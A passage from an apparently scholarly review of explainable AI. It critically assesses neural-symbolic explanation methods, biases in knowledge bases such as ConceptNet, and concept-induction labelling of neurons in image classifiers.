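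Bennetot and colleagues also hope that explanations from such a system will be close to human reasoning. But it is less clear than it used to be that human reasoning is symbolic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that neural networks now produce the kinds of behaviour that researchers had used as evidence for symbolic processes in the mind. It argues that symbols are still important for describing the problems that human thought solves, but that new evidence is needed to show that the mind solves them by manipulating symbols. This weakens the comparison with human reasoning, although people still explain things to each other in words.

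Human explanations are also a questionable example to copy. Bennetot and colleagues mention that people are used to justifying their decisions afterwards without fully knowing how they made them. A system that imitated this could give explanations that sound natural but misdescribe how it reached its decisions.

### Besold and Uckelman's four requirements

A year after the paper by Doran, Schulz and Besold, Besold returned to the question with Uckelman. Besold and Uckelman list four properties that an explanation from an AI system must have:

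- *Communicative effectiveness*: the user understands the explanation and its consequences well enough to deal with the system better afterwards.
- *Sufficient accuracy*: the explanation is accurate enough for the situation, though it may give up some accuracy to be easier to understand.
- *Sufficient truth*: it need only approximate the truth.
- *Epistemic satisfaction*: the user feels that her search for an explanation is over.

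Besold and Uckelman consider each of the four properties necessary and all four together sufficient, and they include neither a knowledge base nor a reasoner among them. They mention the earlier demand for a line of reasoning when they review existing methods, but do not make it a requirement. By this later standard, a graph or a what-if answer can be a full explanation if it has all four properties.

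A system can also have both a knowledge base and a reasoner and still fail to give explanations that people understand. Besold and Uckelman discuss explanation-based learning, a method from the 1980s in which a program uses background knowledge to prove that each training example is an instance of the concept it is learning. For example, it might prove that an object is a cup from the facts that it is light, is stable and can hold liquid. This proof is a line of reasoning from features to a conclusion, as Doran and colleagues require. But Besold and Uckelman judge that such explanations can be far from anything a person would understand, for example as an account of causes.

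The factory system could have a similar problem. Its derivation is easy to follow, but it is accurate only if the network relied on the machinery and the hard hats. A user who wondered why the system had not answered "trade fair" would also still lack an explanation.

A larger knowledge base may not always help a reasoner explain more. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) gives a reason for this doubt, using a highly idealized model of explanation as a search through networks of knowledge. In this model, explanation can fail even with complete knowledge, perfect communication and no conflict of interest, and explainers who know more may find it harder to explain their insights.

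### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on neural-symbolic AI seldom claims that explanations strictly require a knowledge base and inference. *Neurosymbolic Inference On Foundation Models For Remote Sensing Text-to-image Retrieval* (2025), which is about searching aerial and satellite images, comes close. It calls it "crucial" to include structured background knowledge from the outset instead of relying only on post-hoc explanations, which are often inaccessible to non-experts. This inaccessibility is a good reason to look for better explanations, but it does not show that only background knowledge can provide them.

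*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) describes symbolic representations as "human-understandable by construction". This is too optimistic, because people's understanding of logic programs depends partly on whether the symbols are familiar. The paper's example of a suitable design is NLProlog, which builds its answers from explicit proof steps. However, each step still includes an opaque calculation of text similarity.

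Others make the weaker claim that knowledge improves explanations. According to *NEURON* (2026), a paper on clinical explanations, methods that use medical ontologies can produce explanations that are more causal, more faithful and closer to established medical knowledge. The last two aims can conflict, since a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would have contradicted medical knowledge. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026) survey how symbolic components can improve explanations and reasoning in particular tasks. They acknowledge that the success of neural networks has raised doubts about whether systems that combine neural and symbolic components can compete.

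*ReasonX* uses background knowledge in the form of numerical constraints, and one benefit it describes is better advice on how to change a decision. Even a simple constraint on age, for example, could prevent the program from advising an applicant to become younger.

Sawant and Krejčí want to reconstruct a network's algorithms from its parameters, and they look to neuro-symbolic methods to turn what the network has learned into explicit rules. The symbols in those rules would then come from the network instead of an outside expert.

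Marra and colleagues offer a more qualified defence of combined systems. They think such a system is typically interpretable by design if its reasoning is not too complex and its symbols have the intended meanings. A user can then trace a prediction back to the symbols behind it and correct any that are wrong. But this explanation is faithful only to the symbolic part, and doesn't show how the network produced the symbols. Marra and colleagues also think that explanations may be optional where people already trust a model enough.

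*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) applies the same distinction to audits. An auditor may want to know why an AI agent took a step at a particular time, what evidence it considered and whether it obeyed the formal rules. A symbolic record of the process faithfully explains the timing, but the explanation of the evidence has to come from a language model's account of its reasoning, which is not guaranteed to be faithful. The paper therefore proposes marking which parts of an explanation the system's structure guarantees and which are only a best effort. It also cites a review by Colelough and Regli, which found that only 28 per cent of publications on neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, addressed explainability.

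## Where the knowledge comes from and what errors it brings

Doran and colleagues proposed a system with an external knowledge base. Because this knowledge comes from outside the network, a derivation from it may not match how the network reached its output. Bennetot and colleagues therefore prefer a knowledge base extracted from the learned system or its training data.

### The man beside the bench

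Their example is a network whose training photographs showed seniors with park benches more often than young adults. The network may learn to answer "senior" whenever it detects a bench, whoever is in the picture. Some invented details show what an external knowledge base would add. Suppose a photograph shows an old man with grey hair and a walking stick standing beside a bench:

1. The network labels him "senior" because of the bench.
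2. It also emits symbols for what it has detected: "grey hair", "walking stick" and "bench".
3. According to the knowledge base, a person with grey hair and a walking stick is a senior.
4. The reasoner derives that the man is a senior, which matches the network's label.

The user reads that the man is a senior because of his hair and his stick. She would probably have given the same explanation, so she has no reason to doubt it. But a developer can cover the bench in the photograph and run it through the network again. If the label changes to "man" while the hair and the stick are still visible, they were not enough to produce the original label, and the derivation did not correctly describe how the model produced it. If the developer then covers the hair and the stick instead, and the network still outputs "senior", they were not necessary either.

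Suppose a teenager sits on the bench. The network again answers "senior", but the reasoner finds no grey hair or stick, so it cannot derive the label. Bennetot and colleagues count this as an advantage of the 2017 design. They assume the knowledge base is correct, so a conflict between the derivation and the output points to a mistake in the network.

The developer gets this warning only when the knowledge base does not support the network's answer. If the network gives the right answer for a bad reason, the derivation hides the problem. This could happen often, because the shortcuts that networks learn usually give the right answer.

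### Four combinations

Bennetot and colleagues compare designs by where the knowledge base comes from and which component gives the final output:

| | External knowledge base | Extracted knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoner gives the output** | Does not explain the network or expose its mistakes | Explains the network and exposes its mistakes |
| **Network gives the output** | Does not explain the network, but exposes its mistakes | (left empty) |

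Doran and colleagues' design combines an external knowledge base with the network's output. It exposes mistakes such as the one about the teenager, but its derivation for the old man describes the network incorrectly.

A developer could instead discard the network's label and let the reasoner answer from the symbols. The derivation would then accurately explain the answer, because it produced it. But it would not explain why the network had detected a walking stick, and there would be no network label to compare it with. Bennetot and colleagues also object that this wastes much of what the network can do.

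They prefer to let the reasoner answer from an extracted knowledge base. If the network had learned to associate benches with seniors, this knowledge base should contain that association, and the explanation would reveal it.

They do not discuss the empty cell, but programs like TREPAN arguably belong there, because the network can keep making the decisions while the extracted tree explains them.

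The two kinds of knowledge base have to meet different standards. "People beside benches are seniors" is false, so it would be an error in an external knowledge base. But if the network has learned it, leaving it out of an extracted one would be an error.

### Training the network to ignore the bench

Bennetot and colleagues also want the knowledge base to improve the network. They propose extracting rules from one network and using them to constrain the training of a second. They illustrate this with a program that captions photographs.

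The first step is a word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. In the example, the embedding shows that "man", "teenager", "boy" and "senior" appear in the same contexts as "person", and the knowledge base records them as kinds of person. A network might also choose between these words based on the background.

The second step adds two losses, which are quantities that training tries to make as small as possible. Both are general versions of losses that Burns and colleagues devised in 2018 to reduce gender bias in captions. The *confusion loss* uses a photograph in which the developer has masked the person. Nothing that should decide between the words is left, so the network should give all of them the same probability. For J words, the penalty is:

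confusion = Σ (probability of the word − 1/J)²

With four words, each should have a probability of 0.25. If the bench leads the network to give "senior" 0.7 and the other words 0.1 each, the penalty is 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27. Training lowers the penalty by weakening the link between benches and seniors.

The *confidence loss* uses the complete photograph. It divides the total probability of the wrong words by the probability of the right one, so it is close to 0 when the network gives the right word a much higher probability. Without this loss, the network could keep the confusion loss low by never choosing between the words.

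These losses are a reasonable way to correct a network, but the knowledge base explains very little. Bennetot and colleagues require it to emerge from the network, yet it comes from the words in the training labels and contains nothing about benches. In their sample explanation, the system reports that it has recognized a person, that a person can be a man, a teenager, a boy or a senior, and that it is confident this one is a man. The user doesn't learn which part of the photograph led to that answer, so the explanation could be the same even if the network still relied on a bench.

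The confusion loss also requires a developer to judge what counts as evidence. A person masked out of a photograph of a care home lounge is more likely to be a senior than a teenager, but the loss penalizes the network for using the setting as evidence. That may be the right choice for captions.

Bennetot and colleagues report no experiment and leave the evaluation to future work. A knowledge base that recorded what a network had learned would have to come from the network's parameters. In 2026, Sawant and Krejčí still presented building one this way as a goal.

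### Recognizing architectural styles

Several of the same researchers later tested related designs on MonuMAI, a collection of about 1,500 photographs of building facades. Each facade belongs to one of four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque. People have marked 15 kinds of architectural element, such as horseshoe arches, in the photographs. A graph based on art historians' knowledge links each element to the styles it belongs to.

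*Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) splits the task between two models. A neural network finds the elements in a photograph, and a program lists which ones are present. A logistic regression then predicts the building's style from this list alone, so its weights explain its choice exactly. For example, the system could report that a building is Gothic because it has a pointed arch and a trefoil arch, and give the weight of each.

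The system classified 94.04 per cent of the facades correctly, compared with 95.69 per cent for ResNet101, a standard opaque network, and 96.48 per cent for the best opaque model. On PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects with their parts marked, it scored 88.30 per cent, compared with 90.85 per cent for the best opaque model. The readable second stage lowered accuracy by about two and a half percentage points on each collection relative to the best opaque model.

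The first stage, the network that finds the elements, remains opaque. It probably caused many of the remaining errors, since the regression reached 97.65 per cent on the facades when given correct lists of elements. When the network detects an element that isn't there, both the style and the explanation can be wrong. A similar design for photographs of people could not use a bench directly unless "bench" were on the list. But the first network might still detect a walking stick that wasn't there because it had learned that walking sticks often appear near benches, and the explanation would then mention the stick.

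*Greybox XAI* also connects symbols with the absence of bias. Familiar symbols, it argues, allow "an unbiased explanation" that two users with the same background knowledge can understand in the same way. It sets three main criteria for a good explanation:

- *Objective*: it contains symbols or relationships.
- *Intrinsic*: it depends only on the model and its data.
- *Valid*: it gives reasons that an expert would give.

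The first criterion is easy to meet. "It is a rabbit because it has a carrot" contains symbols, but the paper gives it as an example of an invalid explanation. The second and third criteria can conflict. If a network had recognized the rabbit by its carrot, the intrinsic explanation would mention the carrot and therefore be invalid.

To test validity, the paper linked an element to a style wherever the regression had a positive weight, then compared the resulting graph with the historians' graph. The graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, was zero. The paper concludes that the explanations match those art historians would have given.

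This comparison ignores the size of the weights. According to the historians' graph, three of the elements belong to both the Baroque and the Renaissance, but the regression treats them very differently:

| Element | Weight for Baroque | Weight for Renaissance |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded arch | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Lintelled doorway | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Porthole | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.06 |

If the system finds only these three elements, it will answer "Baroque". The paper acknowledges that, according to the experts' graph, the building could just as well be Renaissance. So even when the distance is zero, the system can have a strong preference that the historians do not share.

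The paper's knowledge base, which it describes as extracted from the data set, relies on links that art historians provided and elements that people marked in the photographs. An extracted knowledge base of this kind therefore depends on human judgment about as much as an external one does.

### Training a network to agree with experts

Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2022), in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, used the historians' graph during training. Their system also finds elements first and then predicts the style, but a small neural network makes the prediction. Training repeats these steps:

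1. SHAP calculates how much each detected element contributed to the prediction.
2. A program compares each contribution with the graph, where an element has the value 1 for a style it belongs to and −1 for any other.
3. If the two have opposite signs, the program increases the penalty for the photograph or for the part of it that contains the element.

The measure of disagreement is:

misattribution = the larger of 0 and −(graph value × SHAP value)

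Suppose a pointed arch contributes 0.2 towards "Baroque". The graph links pointed arches only to the Gothic style, so the graph value is −1 and the misattribution is 0.2. In the simplest version of the method, this makes the penalty 1.2 times as large.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues then counted the links between elements and styles that contradicted the graph. The best of four versions reduced the average count from 0.93 to 0.55 and hardly changed accuracy, which went from 86.8 to 87.2 per cent. Two other versions increased the count to 1.09 and 1.16, although they were the most accurate, at 88.6 per cent.

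A lower count means that the model agrees more with the historians. The method changes the model so that its explanation looks better to an expert. If SHAP measures the contributions correctly, this change improves how the model decides, but it doesn't show whether an explanation of any given model is faithful.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also report that finding elements first made the classification more accurate, but this apparent advantage was probably due to a weak comparison network. Even without the graph, their best system scored 90.4 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for ResNet-101. *Greybox XAI* later reported 95.69 per cent for the same type of network on the same collection.

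The historians' graph performed poorly on its own. A program that chose the style with the most support in the graph was right for only 54.79 per cent of facades. The graph is correct as a general description, but a Hispanic-Muslim building may lack one of the typical arches, and builders have altered many monuments over the centuries. A reasoner that relies on such general statements will often justify the wrong answer, even if experts would accept every statement.

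For PASCAL-Part, the graph caused problems because it used "leg" for the legs of both people and animals. If the network wrongly detected sheep's legs in the background of a photograph of a person, they counted as evidence for "person" in the graph, so the training did not discourage the mistake. Only one of the four versions reduced the number of wrong links, from 0.45 to 0.42, and all four made the network worse at finding parts.

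Neither project measured whether its explanations helped people predict the model's outputs. Each proposed its own standard and compared graphs to see whether the system met it. Researchers generally assess interpretability themselves, according to *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker's review of papers from 2021 and 2022.

### Correcting a network through its explanations

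People can also supply knowledge after seeing an explanation. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting tested this in *Right for the Right Concept* (2021), using computer-generated pictures of geometric objects. They named the collection CLEVR-Hans after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

Every picture in the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training pictures, the large cube is always grey, so a network can learn to detect grey cubes. In the test pictures, the large cube can be any colour. The second class has a similar confound involving the material of a small sphere, and the third has none.

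A heat map can't expose the first trap, because it highlights the cube whether the network responds to its shape or its colour. Stammer and colleagues therefore built a system in two parts. The first turns the picture into a table of each object's size, shape, material and colour. The second, another neural network, predicts the class from this table. An explanation highlights the entries that influenced the prediction, so a user can see that "grey" was one of them.

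They compared this system with an ordinary network, each with and without feedback on its explanations:

| System | Accuracy with the traps still present | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary network, feedback on heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Two-part system | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Two-part system, feedback on table entries | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Feedback on the heat maps specified which objects the ordinary network should use, but not which of their properties. This feedback made almost no difference here, although it raised accuracy from 84.5 to 89.3 per cent on a larger collection with seven classes. Feedback on the table entries could specify that the two-part system should use shape and ignore colour.

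A user can also give one rule for all pictures. When Stammer and colleagues added the rule that grey should never matter, accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0 to 83.6 per cent, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent. The test classes are the same size, so these figures imply that accuracy on the other two fell by an average of about 13 percentage points. Using a true statement about one mistake to retrain a network can apparently cause other mistakes.

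The experiment is evidence against the strong version of the claim that explanations need a knowledge base and inference. The system had symbols, but no store of facts about the world and no reasoner, and its explanations still exposed a shortcut that heat maps had missed. However, the first part of the system Stammer and colleagues used was already trained to recognize colours and the other properties. If colour had not been a column in the table, no explanation could have included it.

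They also simulated the feedback by supplying the true rules for each class. A real user would first have to realize that grey was irrelevant, and might get this wrong. Someone who believed that seniors sit on benches more than other people might see nothing to correct in the bench example.

### Combining extracted and external knowledge

Mileo (2023), in *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, proposes using both sources of knowledge in a cycle:

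1. A program extracts a graph and rules from a trained network.
2. The developers check these against common sense and knowledge of the domain.
3. The system generates explanations for experts, such as doctors reading medical images.
4. The experts correct the rules.
5. The developers build some of the corrected knowledge into a new network before training it.

Mileo's paper describes a research programme, not a finished system. Her group had previously recorded which units of a network tend to be active together and related these patterns to similarities between the classes. She acknowledges that this is far from a full account of how a network works.

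Mileo wants to reconcile the extracted knowledge with common sense before the system generates explanations from it, and this order could make the explanations wrong. Suppose the program extracts the rule that people beside benches are seniors. This rule conflicts with common sense, but if the developers replace it with one about grey hair, the explanation will again misdescribe the network they are explaining. They should correct the rule for the new network but report the original rule to anyone who uses the old one.

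### Prejudice and gaps in knowledge bases

Bennetot and colleagues assume that an external knowledge base can't be incorrect because the user supplies it. The graph with only one kind of leg shows that even a small knowledge base can mislead a system. Large ones also contain prejudices.

*Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines two large collections of common-sense knowledge, ConceptNet and GenericsKB. ConceptNet grew out of a project that asked internet users to contribute everyday facts, and it also draws on sources written by experts. It stores statements as triples of two terms and a relation, such as "American – is a – citizen of America". GenericsKB consists of sentences collected from websites. Both contain plainly prejudiced statements. One ConceptNet triple relates "lawyer" to "dishonest", and another gives brainwashing as a use of churches.

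To find out how common such statements are, Mehrabi and colleagues collected more than 100,000 triples from ConceptNet and about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB, each containing at least one of 329 words for origins, genders, religions and professions. They hid the name of the group and used two automatic classifiers to label each statement positive, negative or neutral. One measured general sentiment, and the other measured "regard", or how favourably the statement portrays the group.

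| Share of statements that were positive or negative | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| By sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| By regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |

Mehrabi and colleagues count positive statements too, because "British people are brilliant" also generalizes unfairly about a whole group. Results for individual groups can differ greatly from the averages. For some groups, up to 17 per cent of the ConceptNet triples were negative, and the figure for GenericsKB was as high as 100 per cent.

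These percentages are only rough estimates of prejudice. Human raters agreed with just over half of the sentiment classifier's judgments that a ConceptNet statement was prejudiced, and with about a third of the other classifier's. A statement can be negative without being unfair, for example that firefighters risk injury. Both classifiers also missed some statements that the raters considered prejudiced.

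Coverage was also very uneven, with thousands of statements about some groups and none about others. A reasoner cannot derive anything about a group missing from the knowledge base, so it might explain decisions about some people in detail and decisions about others not at all.

If a bank used such a resource to explain why its model rejected a lawyer's loan application, a program that searched for links between concepts might connect "lawyer" with "dishonest". Strict logical inference could not establish anything about an individual lawyer from a vague relation such as "related to", but many programs use looser methods. The bank might then give every rejected lawyer the same prejudiced explanation.

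Prejudices can also spread from a knowledge base to the models that learn from it. Mehrabi and colleagues studied COMeT, a language model trained on ConceptNet to produce new common-sense statements. One of its statements was that Mexicans cause poverty. A developer who used such a model to fill gaps in a knowledge base would add new prejudices to it.

They tried to correct this by removing every ConceptNet triple that was not neutral and retraining COMeT on the rest. According to human raters, the share of neutral statements COMeT produced rose from 55.8 to 60.5 per cent, but their quality score fell from 55.8 to 49.9. The filter was crude because it would also remove true statements that were pleasant or unpleasant. The experiment tested only COMeT, so it does not show how much the filtering would harm a reasoner that used ConceptNet directly.

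### Whether people can check the statements

A defender of knowledge bases can reply that everyone has prejudices, but explicit statements can at least be inspected. Anyone who finds "lawyer – related to – dishonest" in ConceptNet can point to it, dispute it and delete it. The same prejudice in a language model is much harder to remove because it has no separate entry. To reduce prejudices in COMeT, Mehrabi and colleagues had to change the training data and retrain the model.

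The problem with legs supports this reply. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues could identify the ambiguous word in the graph and suggest repairing it by distinguishing human legs from animal legs. A similar confusion would be much harder to find among a network's parameters.

But the reply is more convincing for small knowledge bases. The graph of architectural styles has 18 links, which an art historian could check in a few minutes. Nobody is likely to read 100,000 triples about groups of people, so Mehrabi and colleagues used classifiers, which made many mistakes. Missing statements are even harder to notice, because a reader has to know what should be there.

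People also need access to the knowledge base and enough expertise to dispute it. A loan applicant might recognize an insult to her profession, but she is less likely to spot a false statement about how debt affects the risk of default. If the knowledge base is public, a consumer group or a regulator could check it for her.

Checking the statements can't show that the network used them. A panel of doctors could approve everything in a knowledge base about grey hair, walking sticks and old age, and the network might still have labelled the man "senior" because of the bench. To find out whether the bench affected the label, someone has to cover it and run the photograph through the network again.

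## Naming what neurons detect by reasoning over an ontology

In the factory example, the reasoner started from symbols such as "hard hat". One way to obtain such symbols is to find out what the network's neurons respond to. If a neuron became active whenever a photograph contained a hard hat, the reasoner could take the symbol from that neuron, and the explanation would start from something the network had detected.

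Researchers at Kansas State University have been labelling neurons since 2023 with concept induction, a method in which a reasoner and a knowledge base supply the labels. Their work is probably the most developed test of whether knowledge bases and inference can explain learned systems.

### How concept induction works

Concept induction is a search for a logical description that fits one set of examples and excludes another. It resembles the inductive logic programming that Muggleton and colleagues used, but it works with ontologies. The program receives three things:

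- *P*, the positive examples, such as images that strongly activate a neuron.
- *N*, the negative examples, such as images that barely activate it.
- *K*, a knowledge base that contains facts about these images and about the concepts in them.

It looks for an expression *E*, such as "contains a bed", that meets two conditions:

- For every *p* in *P*, *K* entails *E*(*p*). In other words, it follows from the knowledge base that *E* is true of *p*.
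- For no *q* in *N* does *K* entail *E*(*q*).

Often no expression meets both conditions, so the program ranks the candidates by a measure such as coverage:

coverage of *E* = (positive examples that *E* fits + negative examples that *E* excludes) ÷ all examples

Suppose ten images each show one marked object:

- The five that activate the neuron show a bed, a wardrobe, an armchair, a table and a bathtub.
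- The five that do not activate it show a car, a tree, a bridge, a skyscraper and a park bench.

The knowledge base classes beds, wardrobes, armchairs, tables and benches as furniture. "Furniture" fits four of the first five images and excludes four of the second five, so its coverage is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. "Bed" fits only one of the first five and excludes all of the second five, so its coverage is 0.6. None of the images had the label "furniture". The reasoner inferred it, and without that inference the bed, wardrobe, armchair and table would have shared no label.

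The second condition requires only that *E* does not follow from the knowledge base. If the person who marked the objects overlooked a chair in the photograph of the bridge, the program will count that photograph as free of furniture.

High coverage can also be weak evidence for a label if one set is much larger than the other. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99, because it excludes all the negative ones.

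The search can be slow. Dalal and colleagues reported in their first paper on the subject that one run of DL-Learner, an established concept induction program, could easily take more than two hours. They used ECII, a faster program that searches a more limited range of expressions. Its 50 best expressions for one neuron reduced to 15 different words, including "ceiling", "chair", "lamp", "table" and "window". Most people would infer a furnished room from these words, but the program does not make that inference.

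### Labelling a scene classifier

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied the method to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens, highways and streets. The network classified 86.46 per cent of its validation images correctly. They tried to label the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer, just before the output, as follows:

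1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded how strongly each neuron responded.
2. For each neuron, they took the photographs that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation as positive examples, and those that produced at most 20 per cent as negative ones.
3. People had already marked the objects in these photographs. A program linked each object to the concept with exactly the same name in a hierarchy of about two million concepts derived from Wikipedia.
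4. ECII searched for the label with the highest coverage.
5. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for that label and checked whether the new pictures activated the neuron.

The last step, testing each label on new pictures, matters because a label can fit the original photographs by accident. For neuron 1, ECII proposed "cross walk". Of 186 new pictures found with that term, 165 (88.7 per cent) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9 per cent of the pictures found with other labels. Dalal and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its pictures activated the neuron. Fourteen neurons never activated, and 20 of the other 50 received a confirmed label.

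Coverage was a poor predictor of which labels would pass. All 50 labels had coverage above 0.96. The label "paper towels and jar" reached 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures found with that label activated the neuron.

The test is also easier to pass than it appears. In an earlier version of the study, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) reported that each of the 165 pictures produced an activation of at least 8.72, 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum. But the 2024 study tried 47 more pictures of crossings and counted 91.5 per cent of them as activating the neuron, although their median activation was only 4.13. Many of the pictures it counted must therefore have fallen well below 8.72.

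*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) gives the same percentages and describes them as the share of pictures that produced any activation above zero, which fits the medians. So a confirmed label probably means only that most pictures of the thing it names produce at least some activation in the neuron.

### Different methods, different labels

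The 2024 study compared concept induction with two other ways of labelling the same neurons. CLIP-Dissect chooses from 20,000 common English words using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and does not need anyone to mark the objects in the photographs. GPT-4, a language model, received lists of the marked objects and named what set the positive images apart.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
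|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different labels among these | 19 | 5 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best because it produced the greatest variety of labels. GPT-4 labelled more neurons, but many of its labels, such as "bathroom" and "bedroom", named the scenes that the network had to recognize. Someone who asks why the network classified a photograph as a bathroom learns little from being told that a bathroom neuron was active. "Shower stall and cistern" is more informative, so it is reasonable to value variety here.

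The comparison was not quite even, though. GPT-4's instructions let it name either objects or a general scenario, which may be why it named so many scenes. It also received only one negative image per class, while ECII could use all the negative images.

Dalal and colleagues then tested whether each confirmed label's pictures activated the neuron significantly more strongly than other pictures. They report that 19 different labels from concept induction passed and 12 from GPT-4. Their tables support 18 and 14, which is a smaller lead for concept induction. "Skyscraper" passed for two neurons but should count only once. The two GPT-4 labels that failed should still count because each had passed for other neurons.

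For four neurons, all three methods produced a confirmed label. The first figure after each label is the share of its own pictures that activated the neuron, and the second is the share of other pictures that did:

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | night table (90%, 57%) | dresser (95%, 66%) | bedroom (98%, 63%) |
| 18 | slope (92%, 70%) | dining (93%, 74%) | outdoor scenery (92%, 74%) |
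| 43 | central reservation (96%, 85%) | highways (100%, 62%) | outdoor urban scene (91%, 58%) |
| 49 | footboard and chain (89%, 67%) | bedroom (96%, 56%) | bedroom (96%, 36%) |

The labels for neuron 3 are compatible, since night tables and dressers stand in bedrooms. Neuron 18 was labelled as a detector of slopes, dining and outdoor scenery, which are not compatible, yet all three labels passed both tests. For each label, the neuron also responded to at least 70 per cent of the other pictures, so many labels would have had a fair chance of reaching 80 per cent. For neurons 43 and 49, the labels from concept induction separated their own pictures from the rest less well than the labels from the other methods did. These comparisons are rough because each method had its own set of other pictures.

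This casts doubt on the hope that a reasoner will make explanations independent of the analyst. Anyone who repeats the study with ECII and the same settings should get "slope" again, but an analyst who prefers CLIP-Dissect will report "dining". The analyst also chooses the settings. Dalal and colleagues tried three ways of dividing images into positive and negative ones in their first paper, and the 2024 study used a fourth.

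It is also unclear how much the inference contributed. The labels that passed are mostly names of particular objects, such as "night table" and "soap dish", rather than broader classes like "furniture" that only a hierarchy could supply. CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 differ from concept induction in many ways besides lacking a hierarchy. To measure what the two million concepts added, someone would have to run the same search on the marked objects alone.

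### Labels depend on what people have marked

Concept induction can choose only labels that it can derive from the marked objects. If a neuron responds to warm lighting and nobody has marked the lighting, the program will name something that tends to appear in warmly lit rooms. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that needing marked images is a drawback, but they accept it in exchange for a vocabulary that developers can design for a specialized field such as medicine.

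A label can also fail the test because of the pictures that a search engine happens to return for its words. In the first version of the work, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a wristwatch of that name, though "edifice" later became part of a confirmed label, "edifice and skyscraper". Many of the pictures of crossings that failed to activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, while the network had learned from photographs.

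### What else activates the neuron

A neuron that responds to nearly every crossing is still a poor source of symbols if it also responds to many other things. The third-ranked label for neuron 1 was "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993, almost the same as the 0.994 for "cross walk". Nearly half the pictures found with the "bushes, bush" label activated the neuron. A reasoner that took every response as proof of a crossing would report crossings in pictures of bushes.

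The error-margin paper measures this problem and tries two remedies. One is to ignore weak responses. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip dividing the two sides of a road), responded to 85.0 per cent of pictures without one. Its activation exceeded 40 per cent of its maximum for 19.7 per cent of those pictures, and 60 per cent of its maximum for only 2.9 per cent. But a higher threshold can also make the reasoner miss real central reservations.

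The other remedy is to require several neurons with related labels to respond together. This is what happened with skyscrapers:

| Neurons that must all respond | Pictures of skyscrapers | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Adding two neurons to the first nearly halved the false alarms and lowered the share of real skyscrapers detected by only four percentage points, so a single neuron is often the wrong unit to label.

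In the 2024 study, neuron 6 received the label "dishcloth and toaster", but only 16 per cent of the pictures retrieved using that label activated it, compared with 39 per cent of other pictures. Yet when Dalal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of all 64 neurons, it distinguished pictures with and without toasters with 97 per cent accuracy. The layer carried information about toasters even though the neuron with that label did not reliably respond to them.

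Dalal and colleagues want to show users the error margin along with the label, which is a good idea, but they misinterpret that margin. Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum activation for 12.4 per cent of pictures without a buffet. They conclude that when the neuron responds this strongly, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4 per cent of cases, which does not follow because the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are.

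Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and the neuron responds to all 10. It will also respond to about 123 of the other 990. Only 10 of the 133 responses are correct, so about 92 per cent of them are wrong. A user who had read that the margin of error was 12.4 per cent would trust the label far too much.

Dalal and colleagues checked the margins on 1,050 photographs from the collection the network had learned from, after paying people to mark objects that earlier annotators had missed. In 72 of 132 tests, the false alarm rate was significantly below the margin. For the buffet neuron, the rate at the 20 per cent threshold was 25.8 per cent, about twice the margin. They conclude that the margins hold in general, but their final test included only labels that had already passed, so it was very likely to support that conclusion.

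### Farm images and the background

The most recent study in this line uses concept induction to investigate a known bias in image classifiers, which can often identify a crop or a weed from a tiny patch of the photograph that shows mostly background. On one collection, networks distinguishing crops from weeds correctly classified 91.1 per cent of patches of 20 by 20 pixels, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Uneven numbers of images in the classes explained only part of this success, so the networks had apparently learned something about the background.

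Dalal and colleagues gave concept induction a knowledge base that contained measurements of each image patch, such as edge strength and texture coarseness, instead of objects. A program sorted the values of each measurement into intervals, and the reasoner searched for intervals that distinguished patches with high activation from those with low activation. The study covered five image collections, four network designs, three depths within each network and five patch positions.

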